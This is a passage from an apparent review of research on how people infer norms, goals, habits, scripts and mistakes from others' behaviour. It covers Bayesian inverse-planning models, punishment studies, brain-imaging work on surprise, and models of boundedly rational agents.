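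Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*, avoided familiar norms by using cartoon characters that moved across a screen in a straight line or by jumping. Each of the three experiments had 32 participants, who rated the probability that a group had a norm of moving in a straight line, before and after watching four of its five members. In the first experiment, some characters moved in a straight line and the rest stayed still. Even one moving character raised the rating above 0.5.

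In the other two experiments, the other members jumped. Participants in the last experiment also rated how likely it was that the fifth member wanted to move in a straight line.

| Members who moved in a straight line | Probability of a norm | Probability that the fifth member wants to |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Participants lost some but not all confidence in the norm when one character in four violated it, as one would expect if people think of norms as costs. Desire ratings changed less than norm ratings. Of three models like Tan and Ong's, the best was one in which observers infer the norm independently of desires. Duan and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because participants saw a whole group and because the norms were new, so participants would not suppose the characters had come to want what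 the norms required. This is plausible, but the best model had only a small advantage over the second-best, in a sample of 32 participants.

It is also unclear what kind of norm the participants had in mind. The researchers intended a prescriptive one, but nobody objected when a character jumped, and participants could have given the same ratings by thinking only about what most members did.

Someone who breaks a norm may have tried to follow it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that infer norms by watching others gather apples and clean a river. The agents subtract the cost of breaking a norm from the reward, in proportion to how probable they think the norm is. A newcomer learned most of the others' norms within 300 steps, but reached only 40% confidence that the farmer was obliged to pay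 the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no obligation. It also inferred norms that did not exist. Because the others kept the river clean, it never saw anyone move about while the river was very dirty, and concluded that moving about then was forbidden.

### What a punishment reveals

Casey's request that Bailey return the tray is also a chosen action, and an observer can ask whether Casey might have made it out of dislike for Bailey. MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025) gives the example of a child sent to timeout for biting a sibling. The parent may think the timeout is a fair lesson, but a child who thought biting was reasonable in a squabble may learn only that the parent is unfair.

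Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, applied inverse planning to the punisher. In their model, an authority considers three consequences of each possible punishment:

U(punishment) = α_self × U_self + α_target × U_target + α_justice × U_justice

(This omits two scaling constants.) U_self is what the authority gains or loses. U_target is the harm to the person punished, which the authority may welcome if it is that person's enemy or regret if it is a friend. U_justice is highest when the punishment is proportionate to the wrong, and lower when it is too harsh or too lenient. The three α weights represent the authority's motives. An observer who sees the punishment infers these motives and the wrongness of the act together.

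To control what participants believed beforehand, the researchers invented societies and offences. In one story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's jats. The 358 participants in the first study gave ratings on seven-point scales. If they knew only that the authority cared about justice, punishment raised their rating of the act's wrongness by 1.3 points more than inaction did. The difference was about 0.7 if the authority did not particularly care about justice. If participants knew that the act was wrong, an authority who punished it seemed 2.2 points more motivated by justice than one who did nothing. If they knew it was harmless, an authority who punished it seemed about 1.5 points less motivated by justice than one who did nothing. An earlier conference paper by Radkani and Saxe (2023), also called *What people learn from punishment*, found similar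 results with 100 people and a model that left out the authority's own gains and losses.

The 535 participants in a second study learned more about how wrong an act was if an ally of the offender punished it, or if a rival let it go. This is the outweighed-reason argument applied to the punisher. An ally has a reason to be lenient, so if he punishes anyway, the offence was probably serious. The result was clear when participants knew nothing else about the authority, but only marginal (p = 0.057) when they knew that he cared about justice.

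Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to the first study and used it unchanged to predict the results of the second and a third. In the third, 361 people read about punishments that had good or bad consequences for the authority. The researchers compared the model with regression formulas, one for each judgment, that made predictions from the harm to the offender, with or without the consequences for the authority. The table gives the correlations between these predictions and the changes in people's beliefs.

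| Judgment | Inverse planning | Better of the two formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The model was weakest on selfishness. People thought an authority more selfish for responding unjustly, which the model did not fully explain.

A fourth study tested whether seeing the same punishments leads people to agree. Participants saw an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days. One group had first learned that daxing was harmful, and another had learned that the authority was just. These two groups ended up agreeing on both points. But a group that thought daxing was harmful and a group that thought it was harmless stayed 2 points apart on how wrong it was. They also came to differ by 1.7 points on whether the authority cared about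 justice, though both had been uncertain about this at the start. The model predicted both outcomes, so people can update sensibly on the same evidence and still end up disagreeing about more than they did before.

In the social-cost model, punishment both gives people a motive to comply and is evidence that a norm exists, as Oldenburg and Tan note. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval at no cost to the offender to work as well as one that imposes a cost.

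### Are the two accounts rivals?

Uttich and Lombrozo's argument follows from the planning model once the utility includes a cost for violating a norm. If beta is so high that students never make mistakes, a student crosses the forbidden lawn only if the short cut is worth more than 4 to him, and goes round only if it is worth less. For most students it is worth less, so the observer learns much more from a crossing than from a detour. This is what Uttich and Lombrozo mean when they say that a violation shows how the agent ranks what he values. They also require that the norm apply to the agent, which in the model means that the cost is zero for anyone it does not apply to.

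As an account of what behaviour is evidence for, then, the norm-based view is a special case of inverse planning, limited to norms that have a high enough cost of violation to deter most people. The planning model also covers weak norms, quantifies how much an observer should learn, and allows for explanations such as a missing knife. However, it does not explain where the costs come from, whereas the norm-based view starts from the observer's knowledge of the norms.

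However, the planning model could fit almost any result if researchers chose the costs after seeing the results. To test it, they would have to measure the costs separately. They could find out how much people would pay to avoid crossing various forbidden and muddy lawns, then choose one of each for which the amounts are equal. If a norm is just another cost, observers should infer the same degree of hurry from either crossing. If they infer more hurry when someone crosses the forbidden lawn, breaking the norm affects their inference beyond its cost.

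Observers might also expect the student who crossed the forbidden lawn to smoke under a no-smoking sign, but not expect the same of the student who crossed the muddy lawn. That would be evidence against a model that treats all costs alike, but not against one in which people differ in their sensitivity to norms.

Comparing two towns with different rates of organ donation would also help to distinguish the accounts, because the planning model predicts that the rarer choice is more informative in each town. The closest existing evidence is that declining to share food is more informative in intimate relationships. This favours the planning model, but only indirectly, because close friends who share a burrito are hardly breaking a norm.

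The accounts could also differ over how observers reason. Once observers hear that a student is about to miss an exam, those who weigh costs and benefits will expect him to cross the lawn, while those who predict directly from the norm, as Uttich and Lombrozo think people often do, will still expect him to go round it.

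## Habits, scripts and roles, and what surprise adds

An observer can use a rule to predict that students will walk round the lawn without working out what any of them wants. Much everyday behaviour is predictable in this way. Commuters take their usual road home, bank clerks ask for identification, and baristas ask whether you want milk. An observer could use inverse planning to infer a goal behind each of these acts, but most customers probably never look for one. If so, people infer goals and beliefs less often than the standard model implies, and perhaps mainly when someone does something unexpected.

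### Habits

In research on learning, a habit is an action that an agent repeats because it was rewarded in the past, without considering what it will achieve now. In an experiment by Adams, rats learned to press a lever for food and then learned, away from the lever, to associate the food with illness. Rats with moderate training on the lever stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training continued.

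Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, asked whether people allow for habits when they predict what others will do. They distinguish planning from habit, which psychologists call "model-based" and "model-free" control. A planner works out the best action from a model of the world, which covers where each action leads and what reward it brings. This takes effort, but a planner who hears of a change can adapt at once. Someone acting from habit relies on a stored average of the reward that each action has brought before. This is quick and easy, but the averages change only with experience, so hearing of a change makes no difference.

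The researchers varied conditions that strengthen habits in real life, such as repetition and time pressure, and checked whether participants' predictions changed accordingly. They did not build a mathematical model of the observer.

In the first experiment, 264 adults looked at a map and watched an agent take the shortest route between work and home, either twice or eight times. A new short cut then opened. Most participants expected the agent to take it, though fewer did after seeing eight journeys (86%) than after seeing two (94%). Real people may be less adaptable. In a study of virtual mazes that Gershman and colleagues cite, most participants who had repeated a maze nine times overlooked half of the short cuts that opened later. This suggests that observers expect too much planning, though nobody measured how often real commuters would miss the short cut on the experiment's map.

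Participants then learned that the agent had kept to the old route, and they explained why. Words such as "habit", "routine" and "autopilot" appeared in 43% of the explanations after two journeys and 57% after eight. Many people who had not predicted that the agent would act out of habit therefore used habit to explain the choice of route.

People considered habits in advance mainly when the experimenters mentioned them. In one follow-up, 51 participants read that a commuter called Bob might miss the short cut if he had formed a habit. The more days Bob had been commuting, the more likely they thought he was to miss it, up to a probability of about one half. Another 33 participants read a version that did not mention habits, and their estimates hardly changed with the number of days. People evidently know that repetition builds habits, but may not think of it unprompted when someone is choosing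 a route.

They do think of it when someone is opening a door. In the later experiments, a man starting a new job hears that his office door knob works if he turns it clockwise but sticks if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The table gives their average predictions.

| What participants knew about the man | His knobs at home turn clockwise | His knobs at home turn anticlockwise |
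|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 83 | 41 |
| He was late and acted immediately | 85 | 33 |
| He was early and hesitated first | 84 | 64 |

A planner who had heard about the knob would turn it clockwise, whatever the knobs were like at home. Participants thought that an old habit could override what the man knew, particularly if he was in a hurry. In another experiment, participants also thought he was more likely to make a mistake if he was thinking hard about a meeting with his boss.

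The softmax rule allows for mistakes, but giving people in a hurry a lower beta would not explain the participants' predictions. A lower beta makes an agent more erratic in general, so hurry should also have made participants less confident about the man whose knobs at home turned clockwise. They were equally confident about him whether he rushed or hesitated. Participants were predicting one particular mistake, which required knowing the person's history.

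### What a habitual act reveals

Other participants learned that the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office for the day. Forty-one people chose between three explanations for each version of the story.

| Explanation | Knobs at home turn anticlockwise | Knobs at home turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to turning knobs this way | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
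| He wanted to trap his colleague | 1 | 5 |

An observer using Bayes' rule can treat habit as another possible explanation for an act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 new employee in 100 wants to trap a colleague and would certainly turn the knob the wrong way. If half of the other employees would do the same out of habit, a wrong turn raises the probability of malice from 1% to 2%. If only 1 in 20 would, it raises the probability to 17%. A habit thus makes an act less informative about a person's wishes, as the rule about gowns does at graduation. The participants' choices changed in this direction, but the difference was small, at five people compared with one.

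People also blamed the man less if he had a habit to overcome. On a scale from 0 to 100, average blame was 48 when his knobs at home turned anticlockwise and 69 when they turned clockwise. In a further experiment, participants who attributed the mistake to an accident blamed him more than those who attributed it to habit. Gershman and colleagues suggest that an accident may seem easier to prevent because he had no habit to overcome.

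### Scripted encounters

A script is a routine sequence of behaviour that a person can carry out without deliberation. Ullman and Bass, in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, argue that when observers recognise a script they do not look for goals or beliefs, because they think there are none. On this view, a customer who hears "do you want milk with that?" answers the question without looking for the speaker's goals or beliefs.

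Ullman and Bass first asked 2,962 adults in the United States what percentage of their interactions in the past week had involved automatic behaviour by the other person. The average answer was about 45%, but the answers clustered around 30% and 70%. Age, sex, education, income and profession did not explain which cluster someone belonged to.

About 1,500 participants gave a usable example. At least 35% of the examples came from customer service, such as a shop owner who greets everyone with the same words and always ends by asking whether they want a receipt. Others came from home, including one about a husband who makes noises of agreement while he looks at his phone.

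These figures are rough. People easily forget routine encounters, so the true percentage may be higher. But participants had just read a description of automatic behaviour, which may have led them to see more of it.

In the second study, 1,566 adults watched short video clips of people speaking. The 90 clips were divided equally among nine categories, including advertisements, news, cooking and personal video diaries. Each participant saw three categories and rated every speaker on a single quality (how automatic, informative, engaging, convincing or likable the speaker seemed). When Ullman and Bass split the participants at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings of automaticity correlated at 0.94. Ratings of the other qualities were about as consistent and took about as long, between five and six seconds after a clip ended. The similar times are weak evidence that people judge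 automaticity equally fast, because participants had to watch each clip to the end and may have made up their minds at different points.

Automaticity was unrelated to how engaging, convincing or likable a speaker seemed, but it correlated moderately (0.45) with how informative they seemed. "Informative" has its everyday meaning here, so a newsreader with a script can be informative about the news while revealing very little about what they think of it. Ullman and Bass mention work by Hawkins and colleagues in which people found scripted statements less informative than natural ones, so the correlation may depend on which kinds of speech researchers choose.

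The two studies, which together had 4,528 participants, show that people often regard others as acting automatically and largely agree about who is doing so. Participants were not asked what the speakers wanted or believed, so the results do not show that observers stop attributing mental states to a person who seems scripted. A viewer may notice that an advertiser is reciting lines and still be sure the advertiser wants to sell something.

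Ullman and Bass consider three ways observers might handle scripts. Observers might use the same theory of mind for scripted people as for everyone else. They might draw on their own scripts, much as some theorists think we understand other people's decisions by simulating them in ourselves. Or they might first classify someone as scripted, as they classify a moving thing as an animal or an object, and then use a separate kind of reasoning that does not involve minds. Ullman and Bass think the third is the most likely, but grant that they cannot tell from their data which is correct.

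### Roles and institutions

Someone visiting a bank for the first time doesn't know the clerk's habits, but still knows roughly what the clerk will do. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people have two intuitive theories of the social world. We use the mentalistic stance to explain unconstrained behaviour in terms of unobservable mental states, and the institutional stance, which they consider equally powerful, to interpret behaviour in terms of the roles people occupy and the rules attached to those roles.

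Jara-Ettinger and Dunham propose that a generative grammar supports this stance. In linguistics, a generative grammar is a limited set of rules from which speakers can build any number of sentences. Similarly, someone who understands roles in general could work out the structure of an unfamiliar group from a few clues. For example, a first-time visitor to an office who sees one person hand out forms and another sign them can guess whom to approach and what each will do for the next visitor. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham hold that the stance appears early in childhood and has precursors in other social species, but that only humans have the full capacity to generate such structures. They add that people who can reason about institutions can also create and change them.

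Roles also affect which actions are possible. Anyone can say the words of a wedding ceremony, but only someone with the right role can marry two people by saying them. In *Institutional Actors*, Noyes, Keil and Dunham studied whether children understand that such actions depend on the community recognising a person's role. An observer who knew only the officiant's beliefs and desires could not explain why the same words have no legal effect when a guest says them.

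Ullman and Bass distinguish the institutional stance from their own idea. When a bank or a university determines what a person in a given role ought to want and believe, the observer is still thinking about mental states, but with a strong prior about them. In a purely scripted exchange, they argue, the observer does not think about mental states at all.

Jara-Ettinger and Dunham's paper appeared online in November 2025 as a target article, a type of paper the journal publishes with critics' commentaries. In a blog post on 31 December, also called *The Institutional Stance*, Bownds (2025) noted that the journal was soliciting commentaries.

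### The planner's reply

A defender of inverse planning can accept most of this. A planning model can represent a norm as a penalty on certain actions, and a role as a change in which actions are available. Ullman and Bass observe that norms could be additional constraints within a planning model. If John wants to use an unfamiliar gadget that is normally turned anticlockwise, an observer who predicts that he will turn it that way is still attributing a goal to him.

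Scripts can also be part of a plan. Working out every action afresh takes time and effort, so a sensible agent will store some sequences and reuse them. Gershman and colleagues point out that this can make a habit reasonable even if it sometimes leads to a bad choice. An observer could then explain the barista's question by saying that she wants to do her job and uses a script to do it. Berke and colleagues, whose work Ullman and Bass discuss, have extended theory-of-mind models to cover how much mental effort someone is putting into a goal.

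Ullman and Bass reply that this explanation assumes mental states that add nothing to it. Whether or not the barista formed an intention before she spoke, it seems unlikely that the customer thought about it when he heard the question. They conclude that anyone who claims he did should provide some evidence.

Both sides agree that a customer learns nothing about a barista from being asked about milk, because baristas ask regardless of what they want or believe. They disagree about whether the customer reaches that conclusion by working through the calculation or by recognising a script and skipping it. People's final judgments cannot settle the dispute if both procedures lead to the same judgment.

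The door-knob experiments are harder to explain with the planning model. No norm required the man to turn the knob anticlockwise, and doing so saved him no effort. A modeller can make the model predict his mistake by adding a penalty for departing from a habit. But the penalty would have to depend on how often he had turned other knobs and on whether he was in a hurry, so the modeller would in effect be adding a theory of habits.

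### When expectations fail

If people rely on scripts until something goes wrong, unexpected behaviour should make them start thinking about other people's minds. Ullman and Bass give the example of a cashier who asks "how are you today?" and hears that the customer has been up all night with a sick cat. The cashier would be justified in thinking something was wrong with the customer. The question itself may puzzle someone who doesn't know the script. A German colleague of theirs wonders why American shop workers ask how he is if they don't want to know.

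But people don't always infer a goal when someone does something unexpected. Participants who expected the commuter to take the short cut often cited habit to explain why he didn't. When the man with clockwise knobs at home turned the office knob the wrong way, 27 of 41 participants called it an accident and only five thought he had wanted to trap his colleague. They had just three explanations to choose from, but these results count against the idea that surprise automatically makes people look for a plan.

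Many researchers have used brain imaging to study the effect of surprise. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany changes in nerve cell activity. Certain regions are more active when people read stories about false beliefs than when they read about photographs that misrepresent a scene, which are also false representations but not mental ones. These regions, often called the theory-of-mind network, include the left and right temporoparietal junctions, above and behind the ears, and two areas near the midline of the brain, the precuneus and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

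In 2013 Koster-Hale and Saxe linked this network to prediction error, the difference between what a person expected and what happened. They hypothesised that observers constantly predict what others will think and do, and that the network responds more when a prediction fails.

Dungan, Stepanovic and Young (2016), in *Theory of mind for processing unexpected events across contexts*, tested this with stories about people and objects. According to McManus, Dungan and colleagues (2023), in *How unexpected events are processed in theory of mind regions*, three of the four regions responded more to a person's unexpected behaviour than to expected behaviour. No region showed this difference for objects, so the regions were not responding to just any surprise. In the two temporoparietal junctions, however, the difference was clear only when participants' expectation came from the person's past behaviour,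 not from what the person had thought or wanted. In the right temporoparietal junction, the difference was smaller in participants with more autistic-like traits.

Every outcome in that experiment was a behaviour, so the weak result for mental states might have come from testing expectations about mental states against behaviour. People often don't do what they want to do, so an observer who knows this has less reason to be surprised. McManus and colleagues therefore varied both parts of the story. In the scanner, 24 people read 64 stories that began with either a character's behaviour or mental state. They predicted what the character would do or think next, then learned what happened. Unexpected outcomes again produced more activity in the same three regions. This time it made no detectable difference whether the expectation or the outcome concerned behaviour or mental states.

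The replication supports a link between the network and surprise about people. But participants had to predict every outcome in advance, and the researchers analysed only the trials in which participants had predicted the most likely outcome. Because the task required participants to think ahead about each character, the experiment cannot show whether people do so in a shop or on the street.

### Surprising actions without a story

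In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) showed adults simple animations like those used in infant experiments on efficient action. In some, an agent took a detour when a direct route was open, or switched to a new goal. In others, an object did something physically impossible, such as passing through a wall. The first experiment had 17 participants and the second had 32.

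In both experiments, surprising events of either kind produced more activity in frontal and parietal regions that respond to many demanding tasks. Physical surprises also produced more activity in a region that people use to judge how objects will move. Liu and colleagues looked for a comparable effect of surprising actions in the superior temporal sulcus, which responds to other people's actions and interactions, but found no consistent effect. The right superior temporal sulcus responded more to both kinds of surprise in the first experiment but not in the second.

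Surprising actions evidently draw attention, but this study gives no clear evidence that they also make observers think more about the agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the actions may have been too easy to explain, since an agent that turns towards a different object may have changed its mind. They also did not use false-belief stories to locate brain regions, so their results do not contradict those of Dungan or McManus.

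Whether an action is surprising also depends on what the viewer has seen before. In the experiment reported in *Hippocampal mismatch signals are based on episodic memories and not schematic knowledge*, viewers had already watched particular videos of atypical actions. When they saw these videos again, no brain region responded more to the atypical actions than to typical ones. Several regions that had responded to unexpected events in earlier experiments now responded more to a typical action, because it was not what viewers remembered from that video.

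### Surprise about a person and surprise about a norm

None of these experiments separates the two kinds of norm from what an observer expects of a particular person. Kim, Theriault and Young tried to do this in *Social prediction in the Theory of Mind Network*, using 24 stories about moral choices.

In one story, a fishing captain called Gregory decides not to buy expensive nets that would spare dolphins. In one version, readers first learn that this decision saves his crew's jobs, and later that it also protects his secret trade in dolphin fins. A second version reverses the order. In the control versions, the later information is irrelevant, for example that Gregory drove to his parents' house.

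In Study 1, 554 adults rated the stories online. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to identify five dimensions, three of which concern surprise. In Study 2, another 21 people read the stories in a scanner, and the researchers tested whether each dimension predicted activity in the theory-of-mind network when the last piece of information appeared.

| Kind of surprise | Ratings it was based on | Relation to network activity |
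|---|---|---|
| About the person | Conflict with what readers had thought the agent believed, desired and was like; how much the story made them think about mental states | Positive (p < 0.0001) |
| About a prescriptive norm | How immoral, unpleasant and socially deviant the decision seemed | None detected |
| About a statistical norm | How uncommon the decision seemed | None detected |

Only surprise about the person correlated with activity in the network. The correlation was clear in the left temporoparietal junction and the precuneus, marginal in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and absent in the right temporoparietal junction, which had responded especially strongly in the study by Dungan and colleagues.

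This is only weak evidence against the idea that norm violations prompt people to think about minds, because the norm ratings measured how bad or how rare the decision seemed in the end, not how much the last piece of information changed readers' opinion of it. Readers who had known from the start that Gregory was protecting his secret trade still rated his decision as deviant after hearing about his drive, although by then they had no new violation to react to. The decisions also seemed about equally common in all four versions of the stories, with average ratings between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 7. That left little chance of detecting an effect of statistical norms, especially with 21 participants.

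A better comparison uses the moment when readers first learned of the decision. Some learned that the agent had acted selfishly, and others that the agent had chosen one moral good over another. Readers in Study 1 judged the selfish decisions much less moral, yet the network was equally active for both (p = 0.98). A breach of a moral norm therefore did not by itself produce more activity. However, an agent choosing between the crew's jobs and the dolphins also gives readers plenty to think about, so this was not a comparison between a violation and ordinary compliance.

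The positive result also needs caution. One of the ratings behind "surprise about the person" was how much a story made readers think about mental states. Researchers also use stories about mental states to locate the network whose activity was related to this dimension, so the relation is unsurprising. In addition, the control information was both expected and irrelevant to the decision. Readers may have thought less about Gregory's mind when they heard about his drive because it had nothing to do with the dilemma.

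The online ratings are consistent with this. When readers first learned of the decision, they rated how much the story made them think about mental states at about 5.3 to 5.4 out of 7. The rating stayed at about 5.4 when they learned of a hidden motive, but fell to 3.8 when they read irrelevant information. Readers were already thinking about the agent's mind before anything unexpected happened, probably because a moral dilemma makes people wonder about motives. Surprise may be one of several things that prompt such thought.

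Other studies suggest that norms matter when an observer uses them to predict a particular person's attitudes. McManus and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Saxe and Wexler in which participants read about a happily married friend who would find it fun if his wife had an affair. The right temporoparietal junction was more active when a character's attitude violated the norms of the character's own culture, even if the participants' norms were different.

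People may also resist revising their view of someone they know. Kim, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of Mind Following the Violation of Strong and Weak Prior Beliefs*, cite evidence that observers hold on to their impressions of close friends and members of their own group more than those of other people. Strong priors would have this effect, since an observer who is confident about a friend needs more evidence to change their mind. Their study is among those that found more brain activity when immoral information followed moral information than when the order was reversed. Kim, Theriault and Young found no clear asymmetry. They think this may be because their readers were reinterpreting one decision, while participants in the earlier studies read about a series of separate acts.

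### What brain activity can show about inference

These experiments show that brain regions people use to think about minds are often more active when someone defies an expectation, but the purpose of the extra activity is less clear. The same regions are active in many other tasks and overlap with a network that is active when people rest. More activity after a surprise might come from inferring a new desire, revising an opinion of someone's character, or going back over the story to see what one had missed. Kim, Theriault and Young say that their study cannot determine whether prediction is all there is to representing mental states or only one part of it.

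More brain activity after a surprise does not mean that people were not thinking about minds before it. An observer who used inverse planning all the time would also change their beliefs more after an improbable act than after a probable one, and might show the same difference in brain activity. Ullman and Bass suggest testing this more directly by scanning people while they watch behaviour that seems scripted to varying degrees. If scripted behaviour reliably activated the theory-of-mind network, it would be harder to argue that observers interpret it without that network.

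An act can also be surprising without being evidence about the mind. A customer's sneeze can be as unexpected as an unusual order but reveal nothing about the customer's tastes. To link brain activity to inference, researchers would have to compare acts that are equally surprising but differ in how much they reveal about the mind, and check whether the activity tracks changes in participants' beliefs.

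## Telling an unusual goal from a false belief, ignorance or a mistake

A woman leaves her car in a bay reserved for someone else. An observer who assumed that she knew the rule, saw the world correctly, wanted ordinary things and planned sensibly would not have expected this, so at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong. But the act does not show which one. The observer has at least five explanations to consider:

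- She wants something badly enough to break the rule, such as reaching a pharmacy before it closes.
- She has a false belief about the world, for example that this is the bay her employer gave her.
- She does not know that drivers need permission to park there.
- She planned badly, driving into a one-way car park without checking for free spaces, and this was the only bay left.
- She wants to break the rule for its own sake, perhaps to annoy the person whose bay it is.

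Uttich and Lombrozo's argument about outweighed reasons applies only to a driver who knew the rule and meant to break it. An observer can sometimes find out whether she did by telling her that the bay is reserved. She will probably move the car if she didn't know, but she may apologise and run if she is in a hurry. An observer who can't tell her has to weigh the explanations against each other.

### Ignorance or urgency

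Suppose, with invented numbers, that one driver in five does not know the rule and one in ten has an urgent need, and that neither makes the other more likely. Drivers who don't know the rule park in the bay 60% of the time, whether or not they are in a hurry. Those who know it park there 50% of the time if their need is urgent and 2% of the time if it isn't. Among 10,000 drivers we would then expect:

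| | Drivers | Park in the bay | Share of those who park there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know the rule, urgent need | 200 | 120 | 7% |
| Don't know the rule, no urgent need | 1,800 | 1,080 | 62% |
| Know the rule, urgent need | 800 | 400 | 23% |
| Know the rule, no urgent need | 7,200 | 144 | 8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,744 | 100% |

Seeing the car in the bay raises the observer's probability that the driver doesn't know the rule from 20% to 69%, and that the driver has an urgent need from 10% to 30%. The observer infers a belief and a desire together, as in the food-truck scenes.

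If the observer then learns that the driver had read the sign, the first two rows no longer apply. Of the remaining 544 drivers, 400 have an urgent need, so the probability of urgency rises to 74%. Reading signs is unrelated to being in a hurry, but among drivers who parked in the bay, ruling out one explanation makes the other more probable. If the observer learns instead that the driver has an urgent need, the probability that she doesn't know the rule falls from 69% to 23%, close to what it was before the observer saw the car in the bay. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and Kelley's discounting principle describes it in words.

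The result depends heavily on how many drivers know the rule. If the sign were so large that only one driver in 50 missed it, the same act would have a 15% probability of being due to ignorance and a 64% probability of being due to urgency. An observer who has parked there for years may forget how easy the sign is to miss, and so judge drivers to be inconsiderate when most of them simply missed it.

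Even after learning that the driver read the sign, the observer should think there is a 26% chance that she had no urgent need. In that case, she may have confused two bays, planned badly, cared little about the rule or enjoyed breaking it.

### When ignorance excuses

An observer who decides that the driver made an honest error may still blame her for it. In *What were they thinking?*, Giffin (2018) studied explanations in which people admit to an act but say that their state of mind should count in their favour, which the law often accepts. Theft, for example, requires knowing that the property belongs to someone else, so a court cannot convict someone of theft for taking a coat she believed was her own.

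In three experiments on crimes, Giffin found that people judged offenders less harshly for not knowing the fact that made their act illegal, but this held for one class of crime and not another. Ignorance helped less when the boundary of the crime seemed arbitrary, meaning that lawmakers could have drawn it elsewhere. She found the same for school rules in four more experiments, where she varied how arbitrary a rule seemed. She concluded that judgments depended on whether people believed the rule was arbitrary, not on how the school had actually set it.

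Perhaps people who knowingly break an arbitrary rule show little ill will, so it matters less whether they knew they were breaking it. Rules about reserved parking bays may well be of this kind, since parking in a bay wrongs nobody until someone reserves it. If so, ignorance might reduce blame less for a driver who misread the bay number than for someone who unknowingly served a guest food he was allergic to.

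These experiments concern ignorance of facts, such as which bay one is in. Ignorance of the rule itself may excuse people more or less. How much ignorance excuses someone is also a separate question from how observers decide that the person was ignorant. To decide that, they would need something like the table above. The harm done can also affect their decision, because people more readily say that someone knew about a side effect when it was harmful.

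### Goals behind failed plans

The random slips in the softmax rule do not include the mistake of a driver who enters a one-way car park without checking for spaces. She was trying to park and did not think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a model of observers who allow for this. They suppose that an agent acts as follows:

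1. It thinks ahead for a limited number of steps, which varies at random.
2. If it has not found a complete route by then, it settles on a partial plan that leads somewhere promising.
3. It follows the plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.
4. It plans again from there.

The thinking ahead is also imperfect. At each step the agent picks a possible future state to explore, with

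P(exploring a state) ∝ exp(−estimated total cost / noise)

The estimated total cost is the cost of reaching the state plus a rough guess at the distance from there to the goal. With little noise, the agent nearly always explores the state with the lowest estimated total cost, and its choice becomes more random as noise increases. This has the same form as the softmax rule, but it applies to which states the agent considers rather than which actions it takes.

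The observer in the model keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that fit the agent's moves. It extends a partial plan only when the agent has reached the end of it. Earlier models required the observer to find the best action in every state for every possible goal, which takes far too long outside simple settings.

An observer who allows for short-sighted planning can draw a different conclusion from a mistake. Suppose an agent in a maze is equally likely to want a red gem or a yellow one. Two locked doors stand in front of the red gem, and each key works only once. The agent has one key and could collect more, but it uses the key on the first door and can then never reach the red gem. If agents make this mistake only at random, 2% of the time whichever gem they want, the observer learns nothing about the agent's goal. Now suppose that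 30% of agents look no further than the next door. (These numbers are invented.) Short-sightedness leads to this mistake only if the agent wants the red gem, so the probability of the mistake is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.314, for an agent that wants the red gem and still 0.02 for one that wants the yellow gem. After seeing the mistake, the observer should raise the probability that the agent wants the red gem from 0.50 to 0.94.

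Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model with eight people who watched agents take ten paths through mazes of this kind, six of which involved detours or failures. The model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model in which agents plan perfectly and then act with random errors. On one path, the agent walked away from a key it needed and had to return for it. People soon worked out which gem it wanted. The model with random errors kept assigning a higher probability to the wrong gem, because under that model an agent is fairly likely to undo its earlier steps by accident.

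Eight people is a small sample, so the paper's test on people's actual moves may be more useful evidence. Five people each produced 30 paths in the mazes and in a game of stacking blocks. Given the first three-quarters of a path, the model ranked the true goal first in 79% of the mazes, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the block games, which had five.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two other kinds of mistake. An agent can confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone misspells a word, or it can do something other than what it planned, such as dropping a block. How long an error lasts helps to show which kind it is. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys may have stepped too far, but if she reaches the bus stop before turning back, she probably forgot to plan for them.

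In their first experiment, 18 people judged agents' goals on 16 paths through mazes with doors, keys and gems. In one film, the agent used up a key on the first door in front of the red gem and got stuck at the second. People recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, though they could see that it would never reach the gem. The standard softmax model rated the yellow gem most likely, because it was the only one still within reach. Across the 16 paths, the full model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.87.

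In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the agent spelled "paer", people inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax model assigned higher probability to words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with people's.

Simpler models sometimes did as well as the full model or better. In the mazes, models with only random slips fitted slightly better when the agent's only mistakes were slips. In the block task, the softmax model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the agent corrected them within a move or two, so they looked like slips. But each simpler model failed badly on some kind of mistake, which favours the full model. However, the researchers designed the paths to show the mistakes their model allows, so the experiments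 provide little evidence about which other mistakes people recognise.
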